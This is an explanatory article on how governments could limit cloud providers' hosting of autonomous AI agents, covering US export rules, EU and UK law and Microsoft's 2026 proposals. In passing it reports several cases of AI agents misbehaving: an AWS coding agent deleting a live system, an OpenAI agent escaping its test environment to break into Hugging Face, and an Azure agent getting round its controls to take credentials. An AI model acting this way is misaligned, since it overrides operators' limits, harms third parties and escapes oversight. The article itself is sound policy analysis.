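# Government limits on cloud providers' hosting of autonomous AI agents

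## What it means to host an autonomous agent

An autonomous agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and accounts, without a person approving each step. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono et al., 2025) describes cloud deployment, in which customers run agents on rented computers, as the dominant way of running them. A government that wants to limit what agents do can therefore regulate the companies that rent out the computers. It can require them to keep records, check who their customers are, or switch an agent off. No government yet has a full set of such rules in force.

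Governments look to cloud providers because a few large firms own much of the physical equipment and can cut off anyone who rents it. The main reason to doubt this approach is that an agent needs very little equipment, and cheap servers are sold everywhere.

### The companies that rent out computers

A cloud provider is a company that rents out computing power, storage or networking over the internet. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, reports that businesses worldwide spent $168 billion on these services in the third quarter of 2026, using figures from the analyst firm Synergy Research Group. Amazon Web Services took 26 per cent of that, Microsoft 19 and Google 16. Together, these three American companies have 61 per cent of the market. Channel Dive, using figures from the same analysts, reported 63 per cent a year earlier, when the market totalled $107 billion.

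Neoclouds are smaller cloud providers that mainly rent out AI chips. The largest is CoreWeave, with 2 per cent of the market; others include Crusoe, Nebius and Lambda. The same ranking now includes two AI developers: Anthropic, which makes the Claude models (2 per cent), and SpaceX, which bought the developer xAI this year (3 per cent). Resellers buy capacity from a cloud provider and rent it out under their own name. The provider has a record of the reseller but not of the person using the machine, whom the reseller may not have recorded either.

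Cloud providers mostly know what they need to bill customers and keep the machines running. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that providers secure, record, verify and enforce on behalf of regulators, draws on providers' privacy policies and interviews with six of the companies. Providers hold customers' names, billing addresses, card details, IP addresses and access times. They also know which hardware each customer ordered and for how many hours, and they track power use and network traffic. The hours billed are much harder to fake than a name or address. Providers design their services so that they normally cannot inspect customers' code or data, which means a provider may not know that a server is running an agent.

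### Taking one agent apart

Suppose a building-supplies wholesaler uses an agent to handle its suppliers' invoices. When an invoice arrives by email, it goes to a control program, the ordinary software that runs the agent's loop, stores its memory and calls the model. The control program sends the invoice text, the wholesaler's instructions and a list of available tools to a model endpoint, the service where the AI model runs. The model outputs a request to look up the matching purchase order. The control program runs that query in the wholesaler's accounting service and returns the result to the model, which compares the two amounts and outputs a payment request. The control program then sends the payment instruction to the bank, records what it did and waits for the next email.

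The model returns text and the control program turns that text into action, so the model never interacts with the bank directly. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) describes the same cycle in general terms, with an agent that plans, selects a tool, acts, evaluates the outcome, and decides on the next step. An agent can chain dozens of actions this way without human input.

Nearly all the heavy computing happens at the endpoint, so the control program can run on a very small machine. OpenClaw is a ready-made control program, and *DigitalOcean*, its setup guide for that cloud provider, recommends a server with one processor core and 1 GB of memory, at about $6 a month. Setup takes about twenty minutes. The guide also lists a Hetzner server for €3.79 and a free offer from Oracle. It advises calling a model over the internet because a local one does not fit in 1 GB. The agent's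 settings, session data and memory are stored in ordinary folders that survive a restart, and a single command makes a backup that the operator can move to another provider.

Servers like this barely register in the figures that regulators usually consult. Ten thousand of them would bring in $180,000 a quarter, roughly a millionth of the cloud market, so market shares are a poor map of where control programs run. Measures of computing power fare no better. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) would have providers total each customer's use from allocation logs, billing records and usage metrics, with a formula that comes from Heim and colleagues:

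compute (FLOP) = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of accelerators

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and an accelerator here means an AI chip. A customer who runs eight chips for a day at 40 per cent utilisation, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, uses about 2.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The wholesaler's $6 server has no accelerators, so its total accelerator FLOP is zero no matter how busy the agent is.

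The model endpoint may belong to a different company. According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026), that company sees the text going in and out, the time, the session and the customer's account. It does not see the server, the tools or what the agent did with the answer. Checking customers also differs at an endpoint. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that checks designed for AI training deal with large, identifiable customers who commit to long jobs, whereas an endpoint receives a great many small requests, many of them generated by programs.

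Still other companies run the email, the accounting service and the bank. Bodea and colleagues analyze a similar case, a financial-compliance application in which two agents share the work and use an outside model, a fraud-scoring service and a database of regulations. They write that the parts of such a system are "rarely co-located or controlled by a single party".

So "the host" of the invoice agent could mean the company that rents out the server, the company that runs the model, or the company that runs the accounting service where the agent does its work. A rule has to say which of them it binds, because the effects differ:

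- If the server company cuts the agent off, the wholesaler can restore its backup on another server, and its model account still works.
- If the model company closes the account, the control program stays up, and the wholesaler can connect it to another vendor's model.
- If the accounting service withdraws access, the agent can no longer look up purchase orders, though it can still send emails and, unless the bank acts too, payments.

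Definitions written for another purpose can miss all of this. Heim and colleagues were concerned with the most capable AI models, so their definition of a compute provider covers companies that rent out hardware but not services that offer a ready-made model. They also confine their scheme to very large users. A legislator who copied that scope into a law on agents would exempt the typical model endpoint because it offers a ready-made model, and the $6 server because its user is too small.

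A single firm sometimes runs several parts of an agent. Anthropic runs the whole agent for customers of its Managed Agents service. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* explains that the control program runs apart from the sandbox, the closed-off environment where the agent's code executes, and that a session log records every model call, tool call and result. A company in that position can reconstruct an entire run, which a company that only rents out servers cannot do. DigitalOcean falls between these two cases. It rents out small servers and promotes its own model service for long-running agents, but also supports OpenClaw with Claude or GPT models.

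A customer can also avoid using an outside endpoint by downloading an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, and running it on chips rented from a neocloud. The neocloud then hosts the model but normally cannot read its inputs and outputs. If the customer owns the chips, no cloud provider is involved. Ansari warns that rules aimed only at the largest clouds would leave open-weight models ungoverned.

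### Who is in control

Ordinarily, a known customer, such as a wholesaler, runs the agent for its own purposes. The customer has a contract, a payment card on file and someone who answers the phone. Its agent may still do damage. Chocron and colleagues give the example of a misconfigured price-monitoring agent that overwhelms another company's service. That company can see the traffic in its logs but cannot tell which account is behind it. Once someone identifies the account, the customer will usually want to fix the fault, so good records may be all that a government needs to require.

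Even a customer's real name does not identify a particular agent, because one customer can run many. Csernatoni and Pawlak report that about 17,000 people stood behind the 1.5 million agent accounts on Moltbook, a social network for agents that opened in January 2026, an average of nearly ninety each. An agent identifier is a record attached to an agent that names the system and the person or company responsible for it. It could distinguish between a customer's agents, provided that the operator attaches it truthfully.

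Some customers misuse agents deliberately. Someone might rent a server under a false name and have an agent send forged invoices to a thousand wholesalers. Chocron and colleagues cite more serious real cases, including a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly thirty targets, and a lone operator who combined Claude Code with an OpenAI model to break into several Mexican government bodies. Such customers have good reason to lie, so any check on them has to withstand deception. Asking them to correct the agent's behaviour is pointless, since the agent is doing what they want.

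An agent may also act against its operator's wishes, or with no operator in control. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, separate an authorised agent that exceeds its brief from an agent that escapes and acquires resources of its own. They place in the former group a coding agent at Amazon Web Services that received a routine bug to fix in December 2025, decided to delete and rebuild the live system, and caused a 13-hour outage. Everybody knew whose agent it was, and the operator had both the wish and the means to stop it. (The border with plain misconfiguration is blurred, and a law would probably have to treat the two alike.)

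When an agent has escaped, the cloud provider may have no one to contact who controls it. The name on the account could belong to a person who has lost control of the agent, or whose identity the agent has used. Bollinger and colleagues point out that such an agent would need continued access to one or more commercial endpoints, but would not need to steal a model's parameters or rent AI chips. Customers can currently get that access under a pseudonym. Writing in June 2026, Bollinger and colleagues judged that no system had fully shown the abilities this would take. An OpenAI agent soon cast doubt on that judgement when it broke out of its test environment and into the AI platform Hugging Face. For escaped agents, the power to cut off service matters most, and a customer check helps mainly by making the account harder to open.

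A provider cannot easily tell these situations apart because in each it may see a small server exchanging encrypted traffic with a model endpoint. The experts Bollinger and colleagues interviewed thought that a rogue agent's use of computing power would be hard to distinguish from legitimate automated traffic.

### What a limit can require

The table lists the duties governments could impose, roughly from lightest to heaviest, and shows how each would apply to the company that rents the server to the wholesaler.

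| Form of limit | What the provider must do | In the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| Record keeping | Keep account, payment and usage records for a set period | Investigators can later learn who rented the server |
| Customer checks | Establish who the customer is and who controls it | The wholesaler names its owners before it gets the server |
| Incident reports | Tell an authority about serious harm or suspicious use | The provider reports that the agent has paid a forged invoice |
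| Conditions on agents | Host only agents that meet set terms | The agent carries an identifier and keeps a log of its actions |
| Licences | Serve only customers or agents that hold a permit | The wholesaler applies for approval before the agent may run |
| Orders to stop service | Suspend a named customer, server or agent on demand | The provider shuts the server down the same day |
| Bans | Refuse a whole class of agents or customers | No agent may make payments, the wholesaler's included |

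The ranking is approximate. An order to stop one fraudster's server burdens nobody else, but a customer check burdens every honest buyer of a $6 machine.

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks, named after the banking practice, cover more than a customer's name and card number. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists identity, beneficial ownership (the people who ultimately own or control the customer), key personnel and stated purpose. Proposals often combine these checks with other duties. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would require large providers to verify customers above a threshold of computing power, log their use, report suspicious activity and refuse unverified customers, and inspectors would check the files. It targets the training of advanced models, and an agent's control program would use far too little computing power to reach such a threshold.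 Csernatoni and Pawlak focus on agents already in use, and ask for action logs, incident reports and a way to suspend a system whose behaviour changes.

Conditions on agents are hard to verify because the provider does not normally look inside the server. One solution is attestation, which provides cryptographic evidence of which software a machine is running without revealing the customer's data. Orders to stop service are hard to limit to the agent. Heim and colleagues rate closing an account as highly feasible and already common, but found that a provider could not single out a particular model without seeing the customer's code or data. If the wholesaler keeps its web shop and its agent on the same server, the provider may have to take down both.

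The law must also settle what happens to a provider that fails in its duty. It can impose a penalty, and it can offer a safe harbour, which frees the provider from liability if it meets stated conditions. A provider that fears the penalty may over-block, that is, refuse or remove lawful customers or uses to avoid being penalised. How firmly a provider treats a very large customer depends partly on each side's outside option, which is what each would get without a deal.

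Customers refused by one provider may move to others that check less, which is called displacement. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that a customer can also split its work among several providers or countries. Either takes some effort for a company training a large model on thousands of chips, but the operator of an invoice agent only has to copy a folder and rent another small server.

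## Laws and proposals that reach cloud providers in the United States, the EU and the UK

Most of the American laws and proposals that reach cloud providers try to stop Chinese companies from renting AI chips they are not allowed to buy. The European ones deal mainly with illegal content and the security of the providers' own systems. Some of these texts, mostly older ones, would still cover an autonomous AI agent. Their drafters were thinking of fraudsters and hackers, who can work from small servers, so they set no minimum computing power.

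### Identity checks on foreign customers

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on January 19, 2021, in response to foreign hackers renting American servers. It told the Commerce Department to write rules requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The order covers any service, including free trials, that provides processing, storage, networks or other basic computing resources on which customers can run software of their choice. The wholesaler's $6 server fits that definition. Most model endpoints probably do not, because the customer uses a model that the provider has already installed.

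The order put no duty on cloud providers until Commerce issued rules. It allowed 180 days for a proposal, but Commerce took three years. *Can BIS Control the Cloud?* (Welch, 2024) presents an analysis of the proposal by Tim Fist, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security. The proposal would require each American provider to run a "Customer Identification Program", a risk-based process for verifying identities and keeping records. Providers would also have to make their foreign resellers do the same, so that customers could not avoid the checks by buying through a reseller.

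Under the proposal, providers would also have fifteen days to report any foreign customer who trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. If Commerce found a pattern of malicious use, it could order providers to cut off a foreign customer or every customer in a country. Providers would have 180 days to comply, and the order would lapse after 365 days unless Commerce extended it. Jordan Schneider, who edits the newsletter in which the analysis appeared, called this "pretty lax". Such an order would be close to useless against agents, since an operator could move to another server long before it took effect.

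Of the two requirements, only the identity check would cover agents. Commerce described the models it was concerned about in the training report as having at least tens of billions of parameters, and running an agent's control program involves no training. The identity check had no minimum model size. Providers would have to find out whether a customer was American, but the rule would require no further check of Americans, even one who rented a server to send forged invoices.

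Commerce does not appear to have made any of this binding. The training reports also drew on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The identity check rests on the 2021 order, so the revocation did not remove its legal basis. But *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) still described the cloud in May 2026 as "a largely unregulated channel", and in December Microsoft was still asking for a legal duty to check customers.

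### Renting a chip as a form of export

The American rules that did take effect come from export control, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers. For years the bureau did not regulate cloud services. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, reports that the bureau concluded in 2009 that renting out computing power over a network fell outside the export regulations, and confirmed that view in 2014. Chinese companies could therefore rent chips that the same regulations stopped them from importing. Tan cites INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, and Tencent, which agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 chips.

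On 19 November 2026 a new rule narrowed that freedom. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop customers from getting round the chip controls by using data centres in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule works indirectly, by binding companies that export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips abroad. They need a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to a company based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China.

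"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, a score that combines a chip's peak speed with the length of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, scores about 15,800, so the threshold works out as follows:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100 chips

INF Tech's Blackwell chips are rated at roughly 36,000 each and total about 83 million, seven times the limit. A customer who runs an open-weight model for a fleet of agents on eight H100s uses about one per cent of the limit. An ordinary small server has no chips of this kind, so the rule does not apply to it.

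The drafters anticipated some obvious ways around the threshold. Morrison Foerster explain that the count covers "linked data centers", which share work over a network, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work between two buildings. The control also applies if a data centre switches to a Chinese customer after it has received the chips. Data centres are partly responsible for finding out who owns their customers. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the bureau's demand for "robust due diligence" on direct and indirect ownership.

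Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat is effective mainly against companies that need more American chips, so even a wider version of this rule would have little influence on the hosts that agents typically use, which rent out $6 servers. The bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and may still change the details.

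Data centres inside the United States remain largely outside the scheme. Tan explains that when a chip maker sells to a company operating in the United States, even a foreign-owned one, the sale is not an export and the bureau has few powers. The Remote Access Security Act would change that by redefining "export" to include remote access. If the bureau wrote rules under the act, cloud providers in the United States and abroad would have to verify that their buyers and end users were either unrestricted or licensed, and could face civil and criminal penalties if they did not. The House of Representatives passed one version in 2024, which stalled in the Senate, and has since passed another. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, reported that the Senate had not voted on the newer version by mid-November.

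The bill could in principle support broad rules, but the debate about it concerns chips and training. Tan suggests strict checks on companies already on the American blacklist, audits of customers whose computing power passes a threshold, and licences only for clusters large enough to train the most advanced models. He wants to spare customers who use the cloud for streaming, storage or ordinary business software. This approach is sensible if the concern is China's AI industry, but it would also exempt nearly every control program.

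IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) reports that Congressmen Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced a smaller bill, the Cloud Security Act, on 26 June 2026. Existing law generally stops providers from giving customers' content or records to the government on their own initiative, and the bill would let them report suspected misuse by customers linked to American adversaries. IANS describes this reporting as voluntary, but Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026), citing the bill's text, describes a requirement to check whether certain foreign entities are using American data centres to train AI models. The sponsors differ in the same way, with Gottheimer speaking of legal clarity for companies that want to report and Moolenaar of requiring them to verify users. Even a purely voluntary law would matter for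 agents, because a provider that noticed a suspicious server could legally report it, though only if it suspected a foreign adversary was involved.

### Who answers when an agent breaks in

None of these laws and proposals settles who is liable when an agent breaks into someone else's system, as OpenAI's agent did at Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. For *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, Johnson (2026) asked members of Congress, former officials and lawyers which American laws apply, and their answers varied widely.

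The obvious law to apply is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. Prosecutors have to prove that the accused knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to break in, and Leonard Bailey, who once led the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not rely on the Act as it stands. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, disagreed, arguing that the first company this happened to could plead ignorance, but that after several such incidents developers know what their agents can do.

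The law professor Paul Ohm made the case more sharply at a Senate hearing, saying that the incident reports would read like an indictment if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". The comparison shows well how strange the present position is, but it assumes the point in dispute. A court can find that an employee meant to break in, and can sometimes hold the employer responsible, but American criminal law has no settled way to attribute intent to a program.

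Other people Johnson interviewed preferred civil lawsuits, new legislation, or action by the Federal Trade Commission, which can pursue unfair or deceptive business practices. Johnson also reported that California has since sued OpenAI over the agents' hacking.

All of this concerns the developer. The cloud provider that rented out the server is less directly connected to the break-in, because it neither trained the model nor started the agent. It could also cite *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that a terrorist organisation's use of services open to everyone did not by itself make social media companies liable for aiding a terrorist attack. The provider's defence would probably be weaker if a victim had told it which server was attacking and it had left that server running. Kajunju's argument about repeated incidents would then apply to the provider as well.

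### What Microsoft proposes

Microsoft published the most detailed American proposal on 8 December 2026 in a white paper, *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (Microsoft, 2026). Smith (2026), the company's president, wrote in *AI safety can't wait* that AI systems had defied instructions that year and that AI-enabled attacks had taken down services. Much of the white paper concerns the release of new models. Constantin (2026) reports in *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law* that Microsoft wants Congress to pass a law in the first half of 2027 that would let the government test the most advanced models and halt a release it judged too dangerous. Four other proposals relate to hosting.

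Microsoft proposes wider use of know-your-customer checks. It wants providers to identify who is obtaining "frontier-scale compute" or special access to high-risk capabilities, establish who ultimately controls that access, and watch for later signs of evasion or serious misuse. The checks would be risk-based, so providers would ask more of customers who could do more harm. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) adds that Microsoft models the checks on anti-money-laundering rules and that they would cover intermediaries. The checks would be fuller than those Commerce proposed in 2024, because they would apply to Americans too and continue after the account opens, but the threshold for applying them would be much higher.

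Summaries of Microsoft's white paper differ on which customers cloud providers would have to check. *Microsoft warns AI companies can't be trusted to police themselves* (Giella, 2026) lists a requirement that providers know "the customers who are accessing AI models". Read literally, that includes the wholesaler, whose agent calls a model every time an invoice arrives. *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (The News International, 2026) describes checks on customers who develop AI software. The white paper itself refers to frontier-scale computing power and high-risk capabilities, which would exclude both the wholesaler's server and its ordinary model account. Congress would have to choose between these versions, and only the broadest would require a typical agent operator to identify itself.

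The proposal on agents has no such threshold. Microsoft wants every agent to have a distinct identity, an accountable owner, a defined purpose and permissions limited to its task. Controls outside the model would enforce those limits and keep records that others can verify. At the wholesaler, the invoice agent might be allowed to read purchase orders and propose payments but not to create new suppliers. The accounting service and the bank would enforce that restriction, so the model could not override it. KBY Technologies, which sells IT services, points out that companies can do most of this today without a law. According to a report that KBY Technologies relays, one of the white paper's examples comes from Microsoft itself, whose Azure SRE Agent got round its controls in 2026 to obtain and store login credentials.

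Microsoft adds a safety brake for "high-consequence systems", a tested means of pausing, isolating or terminating unauthorised activity, controlled from outside. "Outside" could mean the operator's security staff, the cloud provider or a public authority. A brake controlled by the operator is enough for a faulty agent, but not for a malicious operator or an escaped agent. A cheap server running a general-purpose agent also might not count as "high-consequence" until the agent did something serious.

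In the last proposal, which concerns computing power, Microsoft wants Congress to authorize in advance a series of increasingly strict measures. Officials would first demand information, testing, safeguards and monitoring, and could then restrict access to computing power or place an activity under stronger public control. Constantin reports that Smith went further on television and suggested that by 2029 or 2030 the largest concentrations of computing power might belong in a national laboratory, "rather than at a company like Microsoft". Microsoft's proposal is aimed at AI that builds more capable AI without human oversight. Limits on computing power could restrain an ordinary agent only through the model it calls.

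Microsoft also wants companies to report defined critical incidents. According to an account relayed by KBY Technologies, they would have to do so within 72 hours of confirming them. Axios had reported on 9 October on a White House mandate for incident reporting. Microsoft still asked Congress for mandatory reporting two months later, which suggests that the mandate has gaps and may not cover cloud providers.

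Microsoft, which proposed these rules, sells both cloud computing and AI models. Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft doesn't follow the AI safety rules it just pitched to Congress*, thinks the plan looks like "pulling up the ladder on smaller rivals". This criticism has some merit. A customer-checking department costs much the same whether it serves a thousand large customers or ten thousand, and KBY Technologies reports that Microsoft already runs such checks on Foundry, its own model service, so a legal duty would mostly raise other companies' costs. Microsoft also has a commercial interest in open-weight models, which, as The News International notes, bring cloud providers customers beyond the few big AI developers. Smith presents customer checks as a safeguard for open-weight models and would exempt those models from government testing.

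However, a cap on private computing power would hurt Microsoft more than almost any other company, and Microsoft says larger providers should share their checking tools with smaller ones. Microsoft's commercial interest is a reason to look closely at the thresholds, which currently affect neoclouds that rent out thousands of AI chips more than companies that rent out small servers. The plan may not get far anyway. KBY Technologies, citing press reports, writes that the Trump administration opposes regulating AI and would probably veto a bipartisan bill.

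### The EU and the UK

EU law already covers even small servers through its rules on illegal content. The Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, lists cloud computing among hosting services. Under the safe harbour in Article 6, a host is not liable for what a customer stores if it does not know of illegal activity or content and, once it does know, acts quickly to remove the content or block access to it.

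If a fraudster's agent sends forged invoices to a thousand wholesalers, the company renting out the server is not liable at first, because it cannot see inside the server and does not know about the fraud. A victim can then send the company a notice that identifies the server and explains the fraud, which Article 16 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires every host to accept. If the host does nothing, it loses the protection of Article 6, and a national court can decide whether it owes damages. The Act was not designed for autonomous software, and it is debatable whether an outgoing email is information "stored" on the server. But the forged invoices and the agent's instructions are on the server's disk, and few providers would want to test the argument in court.

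Article 8 of the EU's Digital Services Act bars governments from imposing a general obligation on hosts to monitor what they store or to look for illegal activity. An EU country could not order cloud providers to scan every server for agents unless the EU amended the Act. It could probably still order a provider to watch one named server, and Article 9 sets out how authorities issue orders against specific illegal content. Checking customers' identities differs from monitoring because it concerns the person rather than the data. The EU requires online marketplaces to verify their traders and domain registries to verify who registers a name, but it has not required cloud providers to verify who rents a server.

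The EU's AI Act binds those who develop AI systems and models or put them on the market, and those who use AI systems professionally. The wholesaler is a "deployer" under the Act, and the company that made the model is a "provider". A company that only rents out the server is neither, but it becomes a provider if it offers its own model or agent, as Microsoft, Google and Amazon do. The strictest duties on general-purpose models apply to those that pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, about 36,000 times what eight AI chips do in a day in the earlier example. The Act explicitly leaves the hosts' safe harbour unchanged.

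Cybersecurity law binds cloud providers directly. The EU's NIS2 Directive, which member states had to write into national law by October 2024, requires medium-sized and large providers to manage their security risks. They must give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The reporting duty covers only the provider's own services, so a provider must report an agent that disables part of its data centre but may not have to report one that uses a rented server to attack a hospital.

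The UK is extending the same kind of law through its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, which builds on 2018 regulations that already cover cloud providers. As introduced, the bill adds data centres and companies that manage other firms' IT systems, adopts the 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines, and lets a minister direct regulated companies to take particular steps for national security. That last power comes closest to an order to stop service, though the drafters had in mind attacks on essential systems, not a hosting company's ordinary customers. The UK has also kept a safe harbour for hosts from the EU's older e-commerce law, but since leaving the EU it is no longer bound by the ban on general monitoring. A British government would therefore have more room than an EU one to make providers look for agents.

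Other European cloud measures have different aims. The European Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act in January 2026, largely to deal with risky suppliers, and in 2025 it announced a Cloud and AI Development Act to increase Europe's data-centre capacity. The EU's Data Act requires cloud providers to make it easier for customers to switch to a competitor. This helps competition, but it may also make it slightly harder to keep a bad customer offline by refusing service.

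Csernatoni and Pawlak conclude that Europe has plenty of regulation but that it fits agents badly, because lawmakers assumed human operators and static software. For example, the Digital Services Act's cycle of notice, assessment and removal suits a web page, which stays in place while the provider assesses the complaint, but an agent can finish its work or move in the meantime.

The table compares the main texts by status, maximum penalty and effect on the company that rents a server to the wholesaler.

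| Text | Status in December 2026 | Maximum penalty | Effect on the server company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13984 and the 2024 proposal | Order signed in 2021; no binding rule | $250,000 before inflation or twice the transaction; up to 20 years' prison for wilful breaches | Would have to identify the wholesaler if it were foreign |
| November 2026 chip rule | In force, open for comment | $300,000 before inflation or twice the transaction; up to 20 years' prison for wilful breaches | None, as the server has no AI chips |
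| Remote Access Security Act | Passed the House | Civil and criminal penalties under export law | None unless Commerce went far beyond AI chips |
| Cloud Security Act | Introduced in June 2026 | None if reporting is voluntary | Could report a customer linked to an adversary |
| Digital Services Act (EU) | In force | 6 per cent of worldwide turnover | Must act on notice of illegal content or risk liability |
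| AI Act (EU) | In force in stages | 7 per cent of worldwide turnover or €35 million for banned practices | None unless it supplies the model or agent |
| NIS2 Directive (EU) | In force through national laws | At least 2 per cent of turnover or €10 million for the most important companies | Must report if the agent seriously disrupts its service |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (UK) | Introduced in November 2025 | 4 per cent of turnover or £17 million | Similar to NIS2 |

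### Privacy, lost business and a view into Chinese companies

Privacy advocates, the industry and foreign governments object to these measures. More surprisingly, so do people who worry about what American intelligence agencies would lose.

Fist raised the privacy problem with the 2024 proposal, using the example of a French AI laboratory that rents American servers. The provider, often a direct competitor, would have to report details of the laboratory's training methods to the American government. Fist replied that attestation could protect the laboratory's secrets, and that billing records already show a great deal, since a customer who rents 20,000 H100s on a fast network is probably not hosting an ordinary website.

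That reply works less well for agents, because the billing record of a $6 server doesn't show whether the server runs an agent or a fashion blog. A provider that wanted to know more would have to look inside the server or watch its traffic, which is open to serious objection. The objection to an identity check is weaker, since most paying customers have already given their name and card number. It is strongest for people with a good reason to stay anonymous, such as a dissident who runs a website from abroad. It also grows stronger when providers may pass records to the government freely, as the Cloud Security Act would allow for some customers.

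The industry worries most about losing business. Tan expects the American market for data centres in South-East Asia to suffer if checks raise costs. The region's market may exceed $30 billion by 2030, and American companies have invested more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Foreign data centres might also switch to Chinese chips to avoid the paperwork. Supporters of controls answer that Chinese chip makers currently have very little to export, and that renting out the best chips helps Chinese companies compete with American AI developers. The supporters have the stronger argument on chips for now, because customers who need thousands of advanced chips have few alternatives.

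The position is reversed for small servers. Fist noted that foreign services can often replace American ones, and that in such cases it may be better to keep the customer on an American service, where they can be observed. An operator who wants to avoid an American identity check can rent an equally cheap server from a foreign company, so a check that only American providers carried out would lose them customers and stop very few agents. A check at the model endpoint would be harder to avoid because far fewer companies run the most capable models, but Executive Order 13984 probably does not cover those endpoints.

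The argument about intelligence is that refusing Chinese customers could deprive American agencies of information about them. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect information about foreigners abroad from American cloud providers, so agencies may be able to learn what Chinese companies are doing while they rent American computers. Tan treats the value of this information as an open question, and observes that Chinese companies seem to prefer data centres in third countries, most likely because they know that the American government can see more in the United States. If so, American agencies lose fairly little information under the November rule, since it cuts off access to the data centres where they saw least. The rule might even push some Chinese customers towards data centres in the United States. The Remote Access Security Act would then cut off access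 to those too, and the agencies would lose more information.

The same reasoning applies to agents to a limited extent. A provider that removes a suspicious customer can no longer record what that customer does next, and an investigator might prefer to leave the server running for a few days to see whom it contacts. This is a reason to let authorities ask for a delay, but it does not seem to be a reason to give up the ability to shut the server down.

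Foreign governments object to the reach of American law, and checks on overseas data centres extend that reach into their territory and cost them revenue. Tan recalls that allies as well as adversaries reacted sharply to the Biden administration's chip controls, and that China answered a later expansion of export controls by restricting rare earths. The bureau would also struggle to police such checks, since government auditors have found it already stretched by the hardware controls. Microsoft proposes a common international baseline, with shared triggers for closer checks and minimum standards for verifying customers and their owners. This would address much of the objection about jurisdiction, since each country would enforce the rules on its own territory, and it would leave refused customers fewer places to go. Countries that earn money from hosting those customers would also have to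 agree to it.

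## How penalties shape a cloud provider's choices

A cloud provider that risks a penalty for what its customers' agents do can check its customers, refuse the riskier ones, or change nothing and treat the penalty as a cost of doing business. Lawyers and economists have studied this kind of choice since the 1980s, mainly for accountants, banks and websites, and much of their theory also applies to agents.

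### When to penalise someone who did not do the wrong

Gatekeeper liability penalises a third party who could have blocked a wrong but did not. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should impose this liability, using the accountants and lawyers of companies that commit fraud as examples. A gatekeeper supplies something the wrongdoer needs, such as an auditor's signature or, for an AI agent, a server.

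Punishing the wrongdoer is normally the better approach, since a fraudster can prevent the fraud at no cost by not committing it. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes the four conditions under which Kraakman thought the law should go further:

- Practicable penalties on wrongdoers do not deter serious misconduct.
- The gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to step in.
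- The gatekeeper can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever other suppliers the wrongdoer could turn to.
- Legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost.

Kraakman also counted the cost to innocent customers.

Direct penalties work fairly well on a wholesaler whose invoice agent damages another company's systems, because the wholesaler can be found and has assets. The agent's producer may have to pay too. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by December 2026, makes producers strictly liable for defective software, including defects that arise as a system learns after deployment. Penalising the cloud provider as well would add little.

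A fraudster who rents a server under a false name is much harder to deter. The fraudster's agent works as intended, so there may be no defect to sue over, and the fraudster may be abroad or have no money. An escaped agent has no operator to punish, and the developer's liability is unsettled. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) quotes a warning to investors that a developer may face claims over its agents' actions "even where the customer configured, deployed, or supervised the agent".

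Cloud providers also have little reason of their own to act. *Law at the Speed of AI* reports that banks have begun to block outside AI agents from customer accounts, understandably, since a bank may lose money or depositors if an agent empties an account. A cloud provider that rents a server to a fraudster, by contrast, collects the rent, while the losses fall on wholesalers who may never have heard of the provider. Spier and Van Loo (2025) argue in *Foundations for Platform Liability* that the case for liability is strongest when the victims are such "involuntary bystanders", because the company cannot lose them as customers. Providers do want to prevent the use of stolen credit cards and attacks that get their network addresses blocked, but an agent that avoids attention causes neither problem.

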